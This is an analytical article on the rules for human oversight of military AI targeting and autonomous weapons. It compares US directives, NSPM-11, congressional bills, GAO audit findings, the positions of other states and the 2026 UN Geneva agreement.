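A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since its chapter on AI is about the future. How much oversight the official's statement assures depends on which decisions count as critical. If only the final authorisation counts, software could do all the earlier work without human review.

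Some targeting experts hope for more automation. One suggestion is to automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This extra check might have flagged the school in Minab, and it would take reviewers' time only when the sources disagreed.

### NSPM-11 and the directive that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it.

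The memorandum hints at what a new directive would contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a switch rather than a gate. A weapon that attacks by default under supervision would meet the definition. A weapon that engineers can correct only after it returns might also meet it, because the definition sets no time limit.

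NSPM-11 also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the older framework prohibited certain uses and set minimum practices for managing risk, while the new memorandum has no equivalent. One of those prohibitions barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

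Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, nonetheless told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". NSPM-11 keeps the emphasis on testing, and it orders a further policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. It is not publicly known whether either keeps the rule on collateral damage.

The memorandum also affects who may set conditions on the use of military AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can block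 or disable an AI system that military forces depend on. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the government's position holds, limits on use will have to come from the law or the Pentagon.

### The bills for 2027

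Congress could turn parts of the directive into law through the defence authorisation act for 2027. Liang compares the two committee texts. The Senate committee's text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then spells out what systems need:

- human operators can supervise them
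- someone can intervene or end an operation
- a fail-safe allows manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Senate text would also write the directive's review process into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's shorter text would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the department decide how to resolve most of them.

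The record-keeping requirement could make the largest difference to targeting cells. An auditor who knows what data led the software to select a building can find out whether the reviewer saw anything else. The rest of the Senate text is less demanding than it looks. A system must allow supervision, but Liang mentions no minimum number of supervisors or minimum time for them to act. A targeting officer who authorises an unreviewed strike could also be said to exercise ultimate responsibility. The office that would have to check the testing also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

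In its text, the Senate committee endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

Neither text is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour, 46 against and 60 needed. Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that may combine the act with government funding. Thune said the wording might come out that weekend. A dispute about whether to cut off money for the war with Iran could still delay the package.

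Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The Senate provisions could still be revived in the new Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind those provisions with Chris Coons, is in line to lead the Senate committee.

### What auditors found in ten AI projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on "responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out the policy's six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring.

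GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and decision aids. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by NPR, gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the tenets.
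- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The answer about monitoring is the most worrying for target recognition, because a force that doesn't monitor a classifier can't notice when its confidence scores stop matching its accuracy. The six projects with known risks may be more dangerous than the other four, or their teams may have looked harder for risks.

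All ten projects had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some were at an early stage. GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Officials also gave their answers in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed.

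The Responsible AI Division, the central office, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's own plan remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share experience between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

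In January, Hegseth defended the priority on speed by saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that writes summaries, but for target recognition it is hard to weigh these risks against each other without monitoring to show how often the software is wrong.

### Britain, NATO, Israel, China and Russia

Britain's rules cover more decision-support AI than the US directive does. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, applies to AI throughout British defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It requires teams to assess ethical risks and organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI. It does not list which targeting outputs a person must review.

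Britain's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can supervise the weapon live or set its limits beforehand. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Under its definition, a weapon that nobody supervises during an attack need not be "fully autonomous" if people have set suitable limits beforehand. 72news.ru reports in a single line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. That is too little to establish a change of policy, and no revised British standard seems to be public.

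NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Members agree to keep humans clearly responsible, to allow "appropriate human-machine interaction" and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover decision-support software, such as the version of Maven that NATO has bought for its headquarters. But each member decides which interaction is appropriate for its own forces, so forces from different countries may apply different checks to the same target list.

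Israel has published no comparable scheme of review levels. At the UN it has resisted a new treaty and preferred the term "human judgement". Its military says analysts must examine each target independently, which on paper requires more than minimal involvement. But without a minimum review time or required evidence, an officer could formally comply even in the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

China has told the UN talks that it favours banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its 2022 paper lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, have no human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, and a drone with a working off-switch would escape it. China sets a stricter test for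 acceptable weapons, which people must always be able to suspend. A drone that keeps attacking after its link fails would not meet that test, but it might not have all five unacceptable features either, so some weapons seem to fit neither description.

Russia accepts that people should control weapons but argues that each state should choose the form of control. It holds that existing law is enough and has opposed a binding treaty. Its position excludes very little, because a state could satisfy it with a person approving each shot or with a time limit set before launch.

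### "Meaningful human control" and its rival

"Meaningful human control" is one of two phrases that have competed in the UN talks. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition and Human Rights Watch adopted it. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty to ensure such control over selecting and engaging targets. Supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation, has time to think, and can limit or stop the attack.

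The other phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a compromise that a UN group of government experts has used in its draft texts. The United States prefers "judgment". Its diplomats argue that manual control does not guarantee judgement, and that a guided weapon can carry out a commander's intention more precisely than a person steering by hand. The Patriot and Vincennes cases offer some support for this argument.

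Those who insist on "control" answer that a person can exercise judgement before launch and then be unable to act on new information, such as a school bus turning onto the road a drone is searching.

Requiring "context-appropriate" control allows supervision to vary with the situation. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea does not need the same supervision as a drone above a town, and a single rule for both would be either too strict or too weak. But the state that uses the weapon will normally judge the context, and it has an interest in finding that little control is appropriate. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting minimum conditions, such as limits on target type, area and duration.

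The ICRC has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. They would limit the targets, duration and place of use of other autonomous weapons, and require that people supervise them and be able to intervene in time. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023, he and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026.

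### What the states agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to draw up a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

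The decision gives the experts a deadline and a task beyond exchanging views. It does not settle what kind of human control the rules will require. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block the result. States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with landmines in the 1990s, but the largest military powers might not join.

Even a strong treaty could leave most of the problems in a targeting cell unaddressed, because the experts' drafts deal with weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention. A program that sends 1,000 recommendations an hour to human officers is not such a weapon, even if the officers have very little time to review each one.

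### Which levels of oversight the texts permit

None of these texts forbids a military from having people review every step, so they differ in how they treat arrangements with less human review. Where a text requires something "appropriate", the table treats the matter as open. The table covers only the published parts of the targeting doctrine, and it takes the positions of Israel, China and Russia from official statements rather than detailed rules.

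| Text or position | Minimal involvement in decision support | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop | Score threshold or minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not covered unless the software is part of a weapon | Permitted, with senior review except for certain defences | Permitted after senior review or with a waiver of it | None |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Open | Foreseen | Foreseen as a possible need | None in the published quotations |
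| NSPM-11 | Open | Permitted | Open | None |
| Senate committee text for 2027 | Open | Permitted | Doubtful, since people must be able to intervene | None reported |
| House committee text for 2027 | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | None reported |
| Britain | Open, after a risk assessment | Permitted | Permitted only if limits set beforehand give enough human involvement | None |
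| NATO principles | Open | Open | Open, but members must be able to deactivate the system | None |
| Israel | Forbidden by the military's stated rule | Open | Open | None published |
| China | Open | Permitted | Forbidden for a narrowly defined class | None |
| Russia | Open | Open | Open | None |
| UN experts' drafts | Not covered | Permitted with context-appropriate control | Undecided | None |

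The absence of numbers is partly deliberate. A minimum review time long enough for a strike on a parked vehicle would leave a ship undefended against a missile, and a required confidence score would mean little without a rule on calibration. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second minimum that exempts urgent defence. This shows that legislators could set a minimum, though it may have to be about that low for anyone to propose it.

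Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. No such threshold seems to have been made public in the nearly four years since the directive was issued. NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. Those methods could provide part of the missing measurement of risk and reliability, but NSPM-11 allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate".
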